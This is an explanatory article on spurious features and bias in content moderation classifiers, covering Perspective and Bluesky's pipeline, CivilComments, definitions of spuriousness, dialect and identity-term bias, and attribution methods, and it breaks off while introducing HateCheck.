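# Adversarial robustness and spurious features in content moderation classifiers

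## How a moderation classifier decides what to flag

Content moderation means finding posts, comments and images that break a platform's rules and acting on them. Large platforms carry too much content for people to review all of it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 1.14 billion posts published on the social network Bluesky between March and December 2025. The company's moderation service had labelled about 11.9 million of them. Software does the first sorting, and *Case as Judge* (2026) lists its usual forms as keyword filters, hash matching (which recognises copies of known files by a digital fingerprint) and classifiers trained on labelled examples.

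A moderation classifier is a model that takes a post, comment or image and outputs a score or verdict on whether it breaks a stated rule. The model learns its criteria from examples that people or other models have labelled, so those criteria may match the rule or something that happened to accompany violations in the examples.

### From comment to flag

Suppose a reader posts this under a news article: "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses." The newspaper's software sends the text to Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which returns a score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. Any comment whose score reaches the newspaper's chosen threshold, say 0.8, receives a flag, which marks it as breaking the rule. The newspaper decides separately whether to delete a flagged comment, hold it until a moderator has read it, or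 only move it up a queue.

The score can depend on any feature of the text, meaning any property the classifier can compute, such as a single word, a spelling or a tone. The word "Christian" and the lack of any insult are both features of the comment above, but the comment's setting is not. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, they note that the service receives only the text, without the author, target or preceding conversation, and scores only the first 501 characters.

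Bluesky handles images similarly. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the company sends each image to Hive, a commercial vendor whose model returns 128 scores for things like nudity, blood and hate symbols. Bluesky's own rule engine then compares some of those scores with fixed cut-offs. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 produces the label "self-harm", and a sexual-activity score of at least 0.90 produces "porn". An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm gets no self-harm label, even if the violation is obvious to a person. Bluesky relies on human moderators to handle rudeness, intolerance and threats.

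Jigsaw scales Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the comments are toxic, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a comment breaks the rule. The scores do not measure severity either. A threshold also becomes outdated when the vendor retrains the model. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which a later version of Perspective re-scored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models. The texts were unchanged, but about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

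### From written policy to labelled examples

Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Annotators have to apply these long policies to label examples, and a traditional classifier is trained on the labeled examples, not on the policy text.

Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves. Two annotators separately labelled a pilot batch of 100, discussed every disagreement, and wrote a codebook with rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity, figurative talk of violence and political criticism. They then labelled the full set, and a third annotator settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve through discussion. The two annotators initially disagreed about 31 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts. They disagreed about 163 of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, mostly over rudeness,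 intolerance and threats.

Companies increasingly use language models for part of the labelling. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at the gaming platform Roblox. One model reads the policy and writes requests likely to provoke violations, other models answer them, and further models judge the answers. Human experts labelled only the test set, and a label was kept if two of three experts agreed. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three commercial language models vote on each item and kept it only if at least two chose the same harm category. With both methods, the judging models' errors end up in the training data. GPT-4o, the reference judge at Roblox, marked as violations 9.34% of the items that the human experts had labelled acceptable.

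The labels can also differ from the policy before any model is involved. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators require only one of the two. Policies also change. *Case as Judge* includes a collection of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which needed a different label after a policy change. A label therefore records whether particular annotators judged that an item broke a particular policy as it stood at the time.

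### The CivilComments data

Much of the research on misleading cues in moderation uses one set of labelled comments. They come from independent English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that Civil Comments, the company that hosted them, closed in 2017 and released them for research.

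For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw paid online raters to label 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The dataset contains the share of raters who found each comment toxic, which researchers usually convert to a yes-or-no label by majority. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities were mentioned. Those 450,000 are not a random sample, because Jigsaw used earlier models to select some comments that were likely to mention an identity.

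Overall, 8.00% of comments are toxic, but the share varies with the group mentioned. It is 13.68% for comments that mention women, 15.03% for men, 21.29% for transgender people and 28.38% for homosexual people.

Most later experiments use the version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models used on data that differs from their training data. That version keeps eight identity annotations: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These describe the people a comment mentions, not its author.

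### What standard training rewards

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is. For a comment with label $y$ (1 if toxic, 0 if not) and score $p$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell(p, y) = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big].$$

A score of 0.6 on a harmless comment costs 0.92, and a score of 0.99 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

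$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, y_i).$$

The moderation policy affects the training loss $L$ only through the labels. Training therefore favors any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not it is related to the policy.

Suppose a model early in training on CivilComments gives every comment a score of 0.08, the overall toxicity rate. Its average loss on comments that mention homosexual people is about 0.78. Raising the score of those comments to 0.28 lowers their average loss to about 0.60, even though mentioning homosexual people breaks no rule. As training continues, insults and threats account for some of the same toxicity, so the mention explains less of it. How much of the effect remains in a finished model can't be calculated from these figures alone. Borkan and colleagues expect some of it to remain, since such systems often learn the simplest associations that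 predict the labels.

A model can also do badly on comments that mention Black people without raising $L$ much, because $L$ is an average and these comments make up less than 4% of the training data in *WILDS*.

### Counting the errors

The table below gives invented counts for 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic.

| Comments | Total | Flagged | Not flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mention Islam | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90.0% |
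| Toxic, no mention | 80 | 62 | 18 | 77.5% |
| Non-toxic, mention Islam | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60.0% |
| Non-toxic, no mention | 850 | 20 | 830 | 97.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 94.0% |

Suppose a classifier flags 120 of 1,000 items, including 80 of the 100 that break the rule. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding items that the classifier flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Precision changes with how common violations are, even if the classifier stays the same.

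The classifier's overall accuracy is 94%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%. The overall figure also hides how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments that mention Islam (third row). It flags 40% of them, compared with 2.4% of other harmless comments. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 60%.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half. The 100 toxic and 900 non-toxic comments in the table form 90,000 such pairs. The classifier flagged only the toxic comment in 68,800 pairs, only the non-toxic comment in 800, and both or neither in the remaining 20,400. Counting those 20,400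 as ties gives an AUC of 0.88. The underlying scores would break the ties, so the AUC calculated from them could be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.99.

A classifier can have a high AUC within every group and still rank harmless sentences from one group above toxic sentences from another. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective's initial toxicity model on sentences built from templates. Among sentences containing "homosexual", it ranked the toxic sentence above the harmless one in 98% of pairs. When they paired harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences from the rest of the set, the figure fell to 43%, which is worse than chance. No single threshold works well for both groups. *WILDS* uses worst-group accuracy because relying on AUC within each group means assuming that the platform could set a different threshold for each.

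For CivilComments, *WILDS* forms 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. Standard training of DistilBERT, a small language model, gave 92.2% average accuracy but only 56.0% on the worst group. The model's errors included missed toxic comments as well as false flags. It caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, accuracy was lowest on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, at 44.0%. Some of these gaps may arise because raters disagree more about comments in some groups than in others. *WILDS* does not settle this, because the smaller groups have too few comments to train a separate model on each as a check.

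### The systems in use in late 2026

Small text classifiers are the oldest of the current designs. A developer takes a network such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on labelled examples. The model learns the policy from the labels, so a new policy normally requires new labels and more training. Such models are fast and need little computing power, and they can be nearly as accurate as much larger ones. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the names of its tasks and categories as part of the input. In detecting harmful requests to chatbots, it came within 1.7 F1 points of the best of six models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and it processed up to 16 times as much text in the same time.

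Instead of training their own classifier, many platforms use one from a vendor, such as Hive, OpenAI's Moderation API or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Customers get scores or verdicts but generally cannot see the training data, which makes it harder to find out what the scores are based on.

Perspective was long the best known of these services. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as December 31, 2026, and the company stopped taking new usage requests in February. Jigsaw cites reduced demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. Replies in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, recommend general language models instead. Researchers will no longer be able to re-run old measurements,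 though Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts.

Large language models can take the policy itself as input. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a developer's written policy along with a post and returns a label and an explanation. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that treats moderation as a yes-or-no question about a supplied policy. Changing a rule then means editing the policy text. Neumann and Turk wrote in July 2026 that cost, bias and weaker performance outside English had kept such models from wide independent deployment, although Meta has begun moving review work to language models.

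Guard models, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, are a related family that checks a user's request before a chatbot answers it, or the answer before the user receives it. Many are fine-tuned to detect a fixed list of harms.

Majumdar and colleagues compared several of these systems on their 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Bluesky's deployed system had perfect precision but a recall of 0.12. Gemini 3.5, a general-purpose model from Google, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 with the full policy in its prompt. Only about 27 of the posts broke a rule, so these figures are based on few cases. Llama Guard 4 did much worse than the general-purpose model it is derived from, with an F1 score of 0.14 against 0.44, and it flagged 15% of a separate set of harmless posts from news organisations, universities and public bodies. Giving it Bluesky's policy instead of its own list of harms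 cut those false flags to 4.5% but raised its F1 score on the random posts only to 0.24. The new instructions had not fully overridden what the model had learned from its training examples.

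## What makes a feature spurious

A core feature, such as a threat aimed at a person, is relevant to whether a post breaks the rule. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to whether the post breaks the rule. Comment length is clearly spurious. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages tend to be shorter than harmless ones, but no rule forbids short comments. Slurs, swear words and the names of religions are harder to classify, and researchers have proposed several definitions that sort them differently.

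### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 contain the name of a particular religion, and 60% of those are toxic. Of the other 9,000, 10% are toxic. That makes 600 + 900 = 1,500 toxic comments, so a classifier that flags nothing is right 85% of the time. A classifier that flags every comment containing the religion's name, and no others, correctly classifies 600 toxic comments and 8,100 harmless ones, so it is right 87% of the time.

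The cue adds those two extra points, but it also makes the classifier flag all 400 harmless comments that mention the religion. Standard training still teaches the classifier to use the cue, because doing so lowers the average loss.

Now suppose a second forum uses the same classifier, and there 10% of comments are toxic whether or not they mention the religion. Flagging every comment that names the religion correctly classifies 100 toxic comments and 8,100 harmless ones out of 10,000, an accuracy of 82%. Flagging nothing would be 90% accurate. The name means the same thing on both forums, but on the second it is not correlated with toxicity.

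### Statistical and causal definitions

The simplest definition compares frequencies. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding spurious features in text classifiers, calls an attribute $A$ and a label $Y$ spuriously correlated when

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

In the example, the probability of toxicity is 0.60 given the religion's name and 0.15 overall, so the name counts as spurious. On the second forum both probabilities are 0.10, so it doesn't. Anyone with labelled data can run this check without knowing what the rule says. But a death threat also raises the probability of a toxic label, so the formula would count even the best evidence of a violation as spurious. The formula works better for listing candidates. *UNMASK* follows it with a separate test of whether a trained model relies on them, because the model may use only some of the attributes that correlate with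 the label.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, adds the condition that the attribute must be "non-predictive" of the label. Since the attribute is associated with the label in the training data, "non-predictive" has to refer to some idea of what ought to determine the label.

Causal definitions try to spell that idea out. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, split each input into a core feature $X$ and a spurious feature $S$, and assume that the label depends only on $X$. The two features may be strongly correlated, as boats and blue backgrounds are in photographs. But for anyone who already knows the core feature, the spurious one adds nothing:

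$$P(Y \mid X, S) = P(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose that in the worked example a comment is toxic exactly when it attacks someone, whether or not it names the religion. Then 600 of the comments that name the religion contain an attack, and so do 900 of the others. A classifier that recognised attacks perfectly would score 100% on both forums.

Even if attacks fully explain the labels, a classifier can use the name because it recognises attacks imperfectly and the name helps where it is unsure. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result for linear regression. With enough data and no constraint on its weights, the model learns no spurious correlation on average, but regularisation, a penalty on large weights, leads it to use the spurious feature. Developers usually add this penalty because it tends to lower the error on new data from the same source, and the setting with the lowest test error lies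 in a range where the model uses the spurious feature. A developer who tunes a classifier for accuracy on held-out comments from the same site may therefore be selecting for some dependence on spurious features. The proof covers only linear models with normally distributed data, although Bombari and Mondelli saw the same pattern in experiments on images.

A related approach asks what would happen if the irrelevant attribute were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the text that would exist if some attribute $Z$ had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed fixed. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

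$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

A sentiment classifier, for instance, should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". This definition is hard to apply because nobody observes the text an author would have written had $Z$ been different. Someone must also specify $Z$. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst must judge, for each application, whether a given dependence is spurious.

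### The competency argument

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) goes further and treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, at least in tasks that require understanding language. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no feature on its own carries information about the label. With two labels, that means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. The paper's example is "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, and reads the whole sentence. Moderation has the same problem with "kill", which appears in threats but also in "this heat is killing me", and a classifier can tell the two apart only from the surrounding words.

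The paper also models how collecting data produces such correlations. Suppose that comments containing some word are toxic half the time, and that whoever assembles the dataset discards each harmless one with probability $r$. For every toxic comment, $1-r$ harmless ones remain, so the toxic share becomes

$$p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

Discarding a third of the harmless comments is enough to raise the share from 50% to 60%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 60% but makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect. A share of 60% is two standard errors above 50% among 100 comments, and more than six among 1,000. When Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, it flagged even common words such as "for" and "to".

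They concede that using "amazing" helps classify reviews accurately, but they are concerned with whether a test shows that a machine understands language. A platform mainly wants correct flags, and a definition that puts "kill" in the same class as the name of a religion doesn't help it decide which of the two to worry about.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that words that predict the same label can still differ. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" also breaks more easily, since it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

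Eisenstein shows that a word can matter even when it has no correlation with the label. Suppose half of positive reviews read "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of negative reviews read "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so neither predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. Real text almost never has this balance, so nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that no statistical test can replace knowledge of the task.

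### Necessary but insufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that the word "spurious" covers two problems with different remedies. Some features are irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review, and a model should ignore them. A model needs others, such as the word "not", to label a text correctly, and goes wrong only if it treats them as sufficient on their own.

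They separate these cases with two probabilities, where $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the text would have after an edit. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label of a text that has it:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\; Y = y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in a text that lacks both:

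$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\; Y \neq y\big).$$

The director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$, and admit that on a strict reading this makes every feature spurious, because some context can always cancel its effect. In practice, the necessity score is the useful one, because it distinguishes features a model should ignore from features it should interpret in context.

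A developer who removes every word that correlates with toxicity risks removing information the classifier needs. Researchers found a similar problem when they erased two kinds of information from the internal representation of a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing whether a sentence ended in "!!", an irrelevant cue they had planted, made little difference to accuracy. Erasing how many words the two sentences shared caused a large drop on the examples where that cue is misleading, because the model also needed the overlap to work out the right answer.

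Estimating either probability requires someone to judge the edited texts, so Joshi and colleagues offer them mainly as a way of thinking.

### Slurs, profanity and identity terms

Under a rule against attacking people, a slur aimed at someone is usually necessary to the violation, since replacing it with "neighbour" often removes the attack. But it isn't sufficient, because a victim may quote the slur when reporting abuse. The slur is therefore a core feature that needs context, although it would count as spurious under both the frequency test and the competency argument.

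When members of a group use a reclaimed slur as a friendly address among themselves, the wording may match that of an attack, and the difference lies in who is speaking to whom. A classifier that receives only the text, as Perspective does, then has no feature that distinguishes friendly use from an attack. The training labels may not help either. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) lists the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in a large Twitter dataset, and two of them are forms of a racial slur that some Black speakers also use in a friendly way.

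Whether profanity is a spurious feature depends on the comment. Deleting the swear word from "this fucking bus is late again" doesn't affect whether the comment breaks a rule against attacking people, but in "fuck you" the swear word is the attack. Necessity and sufficiency are defined for a feature in a particular context and then averaged, so a single score for the word hides this difference.

Whether an identity term is a spurious feature depends on what replaces it. Dixon and colleagues built test sentences from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", which is harmless, and "I hate all ___", which is toxic. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" should not change either label. But "I hate all Mondays" is not toxic, because it attacks no one. A classifier should therefore ignore which group a comment names, but it sometimes needs to detect that the comment names a group of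 people. If it ignored identity terms altogether, it could not distinguish "I hate all Muslims" from "I hate all Mondays".

### How the rule decides

Whether a word is a spurious feature depends on the moderation policy as well as the word. Suppose the comments in the worked example were posted on a gardening forum whose only rule is that members may not discuss religion. If naming the religion counts as discussing it, the 1,000 comments that name it break the rule and the other 9,000 do not. The name is then a core feature instead of a spurious one, and flagging on it is 100% accurate, up from 87%, even though the comments and the classifier are the same.

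The table applies three possible rules to the same features.

| Feature | No attacks on people | No attacks on people for their religion or race | No swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | Core, needs context | Core, needs context | Core if the rule lists it |
| Swear word used for emphasis | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious if it predicts the label | Core, sufficient |
| Name of a religion | Which religion is spurious | Core, needs context | Spurious if it predicts the label |
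| Dialect of the writer | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious if it predicts the label |

A platform that changes its rule but keeps its old labels therefore trains the classifier to use the wrong features.

Machine-learning researchers rarely state the rule a model is meant to learn when they call a feature spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 defined spuriousness in terms of causes. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80) and that a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

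Identity terms show how these reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so the link between mentioning them and toxicity is stable and may hold on new data. A classifier that uses this link will still penalise harmless mentions. If 60% of the comments naming the religion were toxic on every forum, a classifier that flagged on the name would keep its two-point advantage and still flag the 400 harmless comments.

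### Annotators and dialect

Veitch and colleagues distinguish two ways such correlations can enter a dataset. In confounding, a common cause produces both the feature and the label, while in selection, the feature and the label both affect which items end up in the data. News stories about terrorism, for example, might cause confounding by attracting both mentions of Muslims and hostile commenters. Borkan and colleagues name three possible sources of identity bias in toxicity models: a site's users, the raters, and the method of choosing which comments to label.

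Raters can help make a feature spurious, as with African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Raters are significantly less likely to call a tweet in this dialect offensive when the labelling task includes the tweet's inferred dialect or its author's likely race. Without that information, some raters evidently read ordinary features of the dialect as rude.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested. The bias tended to persist among tweets containing the same relevant keywords, so those keywords cannot fully explain it. The paper advises against using the datasets to enforce rules. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) estimated how likely each tweet in one large collection was to be in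 African American English and sorted the collection by topic. The vast majority of topics had no association with the dialect, but some were both strongly associated with Black speakers and often labelled abusive. Much of the bias in that collection may therefore lie in particular subjects and expressions rather than in the dialect as a whole.

Dialect also exposes a gap in the causal definition. If raters mark a greeting as offensive partly because of its dialect, the recorded label depends on dialect even when everything else about the post is the same. By the conditional-independence formula, dialect would then be a core feature. To classify it as spurious, the definition has to distinguish the recorded label, which dialect predicts, from the moderation rule, to which dialect is irrelevant. A test set labelled by the same raters won't reveal the mistake, because a classifier that copies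 their bias will match their labels.

### Keyword sampling

Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains little of it. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Dataset builders therefore look for abuse where they expect to find it, often by searching for particular words.

Wiegand and colleagues examined the results in six datasets, including a widely used collection of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to accompany abuse, and 35% of the tweets were abusive. Many of the abusive tweets were sexist remarks about women commenting on football, so the word most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset was "commentator", with "football" and "announcer" also in the top four.

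To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. They then removed 25 topic words they judged unrelated to abuse, and trained and tested the classifier again on the original dataset. Its F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they removed the 17 search terms instead, it fell to 76.3. Neither figure captures the full effect, because they left other misleading words in the dataset.

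In the same dataset, one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising these people's style or favourite subjects. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the strongest predictors of abuse because of the conspiracy theory that Jews control the media.

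The six datasets come from several sites as well as being sampled differently, and the source of the text can affect a classifier more than the sampling method does. The football test result is harder to attribute to a difference in source, since both the training data and the test tweets came from Twitter.

Collecting posts by searching for offensive words distorts a dataset in a different way. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the one built by keyword search had the heaviest and most varied use of slurs and profanity. Text search also lowered the share of offensive posts that were abusive. Such data contain a lot of swearing that attacks nobody, and what a classifier learns from it depends on whether the annotators labelled it as harmless.

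### Identity terms in the training data

Early toxicity models gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", and Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw traced this failure to this kind of imbalance. The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of how toxic the comments with the word were. In the test set, drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, the toxic share of comments containing "gay" was

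$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58,$$

close to the 60% in the worked example. The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual" and 19% for "muslim", but only about 11% for "black" and 9% for "atheist". So identity terms as such were not the problem in this dataset. A few of them were, and the builders could only have found out which by counting.

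Later work suggests the pattern is general. In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) searched nine hate speech datasets for words that correlated strongly with the hateful label. They found more than 80 identity-related words that are neutral in themselves, many of which recurred across datasets. They also found neutral sentence patterns, such as "Trump is" and "The wall should", but most of these were specific to one dataset.

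That difference affects how easily a developer can find the problem. To confirm that a sentence pattern was spurious, Zhang and colleagues compared its effect on a model trained on one dataset with its average effect on models trained on each of the nine. A large gap means that the pattern mainly affects the one model. An identity word that misleads all nine models would show no such gap, so the researchers identified those words by their meaning instead. They also suggest that the problem may start before any labelling, because language models first learn from huge collections of ordinary text, which may already mention some groups more often, or in more negative contexts, than others.

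### Chess and other harmless topics

On June 28, 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast with grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, citing "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within 24 hours and gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" had caused the block.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether hate speech classifiers could make such a mistake. They collected 681,995 comments from five chess channels and ran two classifiers on them. The one trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the comments, and the one trained on posts from a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43%. They then read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. They judged 82.4% to be harmless and 11.9% to be hate speech, and could not decide on the rest. A typical harmless comment began "White's attack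 on Black is brutal."

The 82.4% is the share of flags that were false, although the paper calls it a false positive rate. The actual false positive rate can't have been much above 1%, because the classifiers flagged so few comments. Where hate speech is this rare, even a classifier that handled chess as well as any other topic would produce mostly false flags. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh say only that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" possibly triggered the classifiers. They did not change those words to see whether the flags went away, and nobody outside YouTube knows what caused the original block.

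Spurious features can be topics, as in the football and chess cases, or matters of style, such as dialect, so a list of suspicious words will miss some of them. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, studied these broader cues by planting them in reviews and emotion-labelled comments. In one test, they used a language model to rewrite comments so that formal language went with some emotions and casual language with others. BERT trained on these comments labelled 89% of new comments correctly when the link between style and emotion was the same, and 30% when the researchers reversed it. When the planted cue was a single word, "honestly", accuracy fell from 91% to 20%. The planted links were much stronger than most natural ones, so these results do not show how far accuracy would fall in moderation. BERT was vulnerable to every type of cue they tried, including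 topic. Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were not reliably better, and neither they nor three training methods designed to resist spurious features withstood every type.

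## How to show that a classifier relies on a feature

Zhou and colleagues knew which cues could mislead their models because they had planted those cues. A moderation team usually has only a finished classifier and a long list of words, topics and styles that correlate with violations, and the classifier may use any or none of them.

Correlation is a property of the dataset, so it is the same for every classifier trained on that data. Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's output depends on a feature, and it can differ between those classifiers. In the earlier example, a classifier that recognised attacks perfectly would not rely on the religion's name, while one that flagged every comment containing the name would rely only on the name.

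To show that a classifier relies on a feature, researchers have to change that feature, leave the rest of the comment alone and see whether the verdict changes. Error rates alone are not enough. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments more often when they mention Islam, it may be using the word "Islam", but those comments may also mention terrorism more often or sound angrier. Relying on a feature can lower a harm score as well as raise it. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) found that image moderation models can treat an irrelevant mark as a sign of harmlessness.

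### Word attributions

Many developers start with word attributions, which give each word in a flagged comment a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. LIME, a popular tool, removes random sets of words, records the score each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the words that remain. A word's weight in the formula is its attribution. SHAP, another popular tool, estimates how much adding a word to the others raises the score, averaged over every order of adding the words.

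Methods that give each word a single number, such as SHAP, can produce the same numbers for a sound classifier and a biased one. Suppose a comment contains "hate" and "Muslims", and two classifiers ignore everything else in it. Classifier A flags a comment only if both words are present, and classifier B flags it if either is. SHAP considers every order in which the words can be added and averages how much each word changes the score. The score rises from 0 to 1 when the second of the two words is added for A, and when the first is added for B. Each word comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so SHAP gives each word 0.5 for both classifiers. But only B would flag "Muslims celebrate Eid today".

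Something similar happens with real classifiers. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets, one with labels for hate speech and one with labels for abuse of any kind. The word "Muslims" had nearly the same average SHAP value in hateful sentences for two of the abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, but the first flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the second flagged 22%. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average of about zero in a third classifier that also flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

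Removing words also produces text that no one would write, so a change in the score may come from the odd text rather than the missing word. Some tools fill the gap with BERT's mask symbol, but that symbol appears in BERT's pretraining and not in the ordinary comments used to fine-tune the classifier. Attributions take little compute and can suggest which words to test, but they don't show how a classifier would treat a different, natural sentence.

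### Paired sentences and HateCheck

A more direct test uses two natural sentences that differ in one respect. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a large set of such sentences for hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried about systems that flag people for quoting hate to condemn it.

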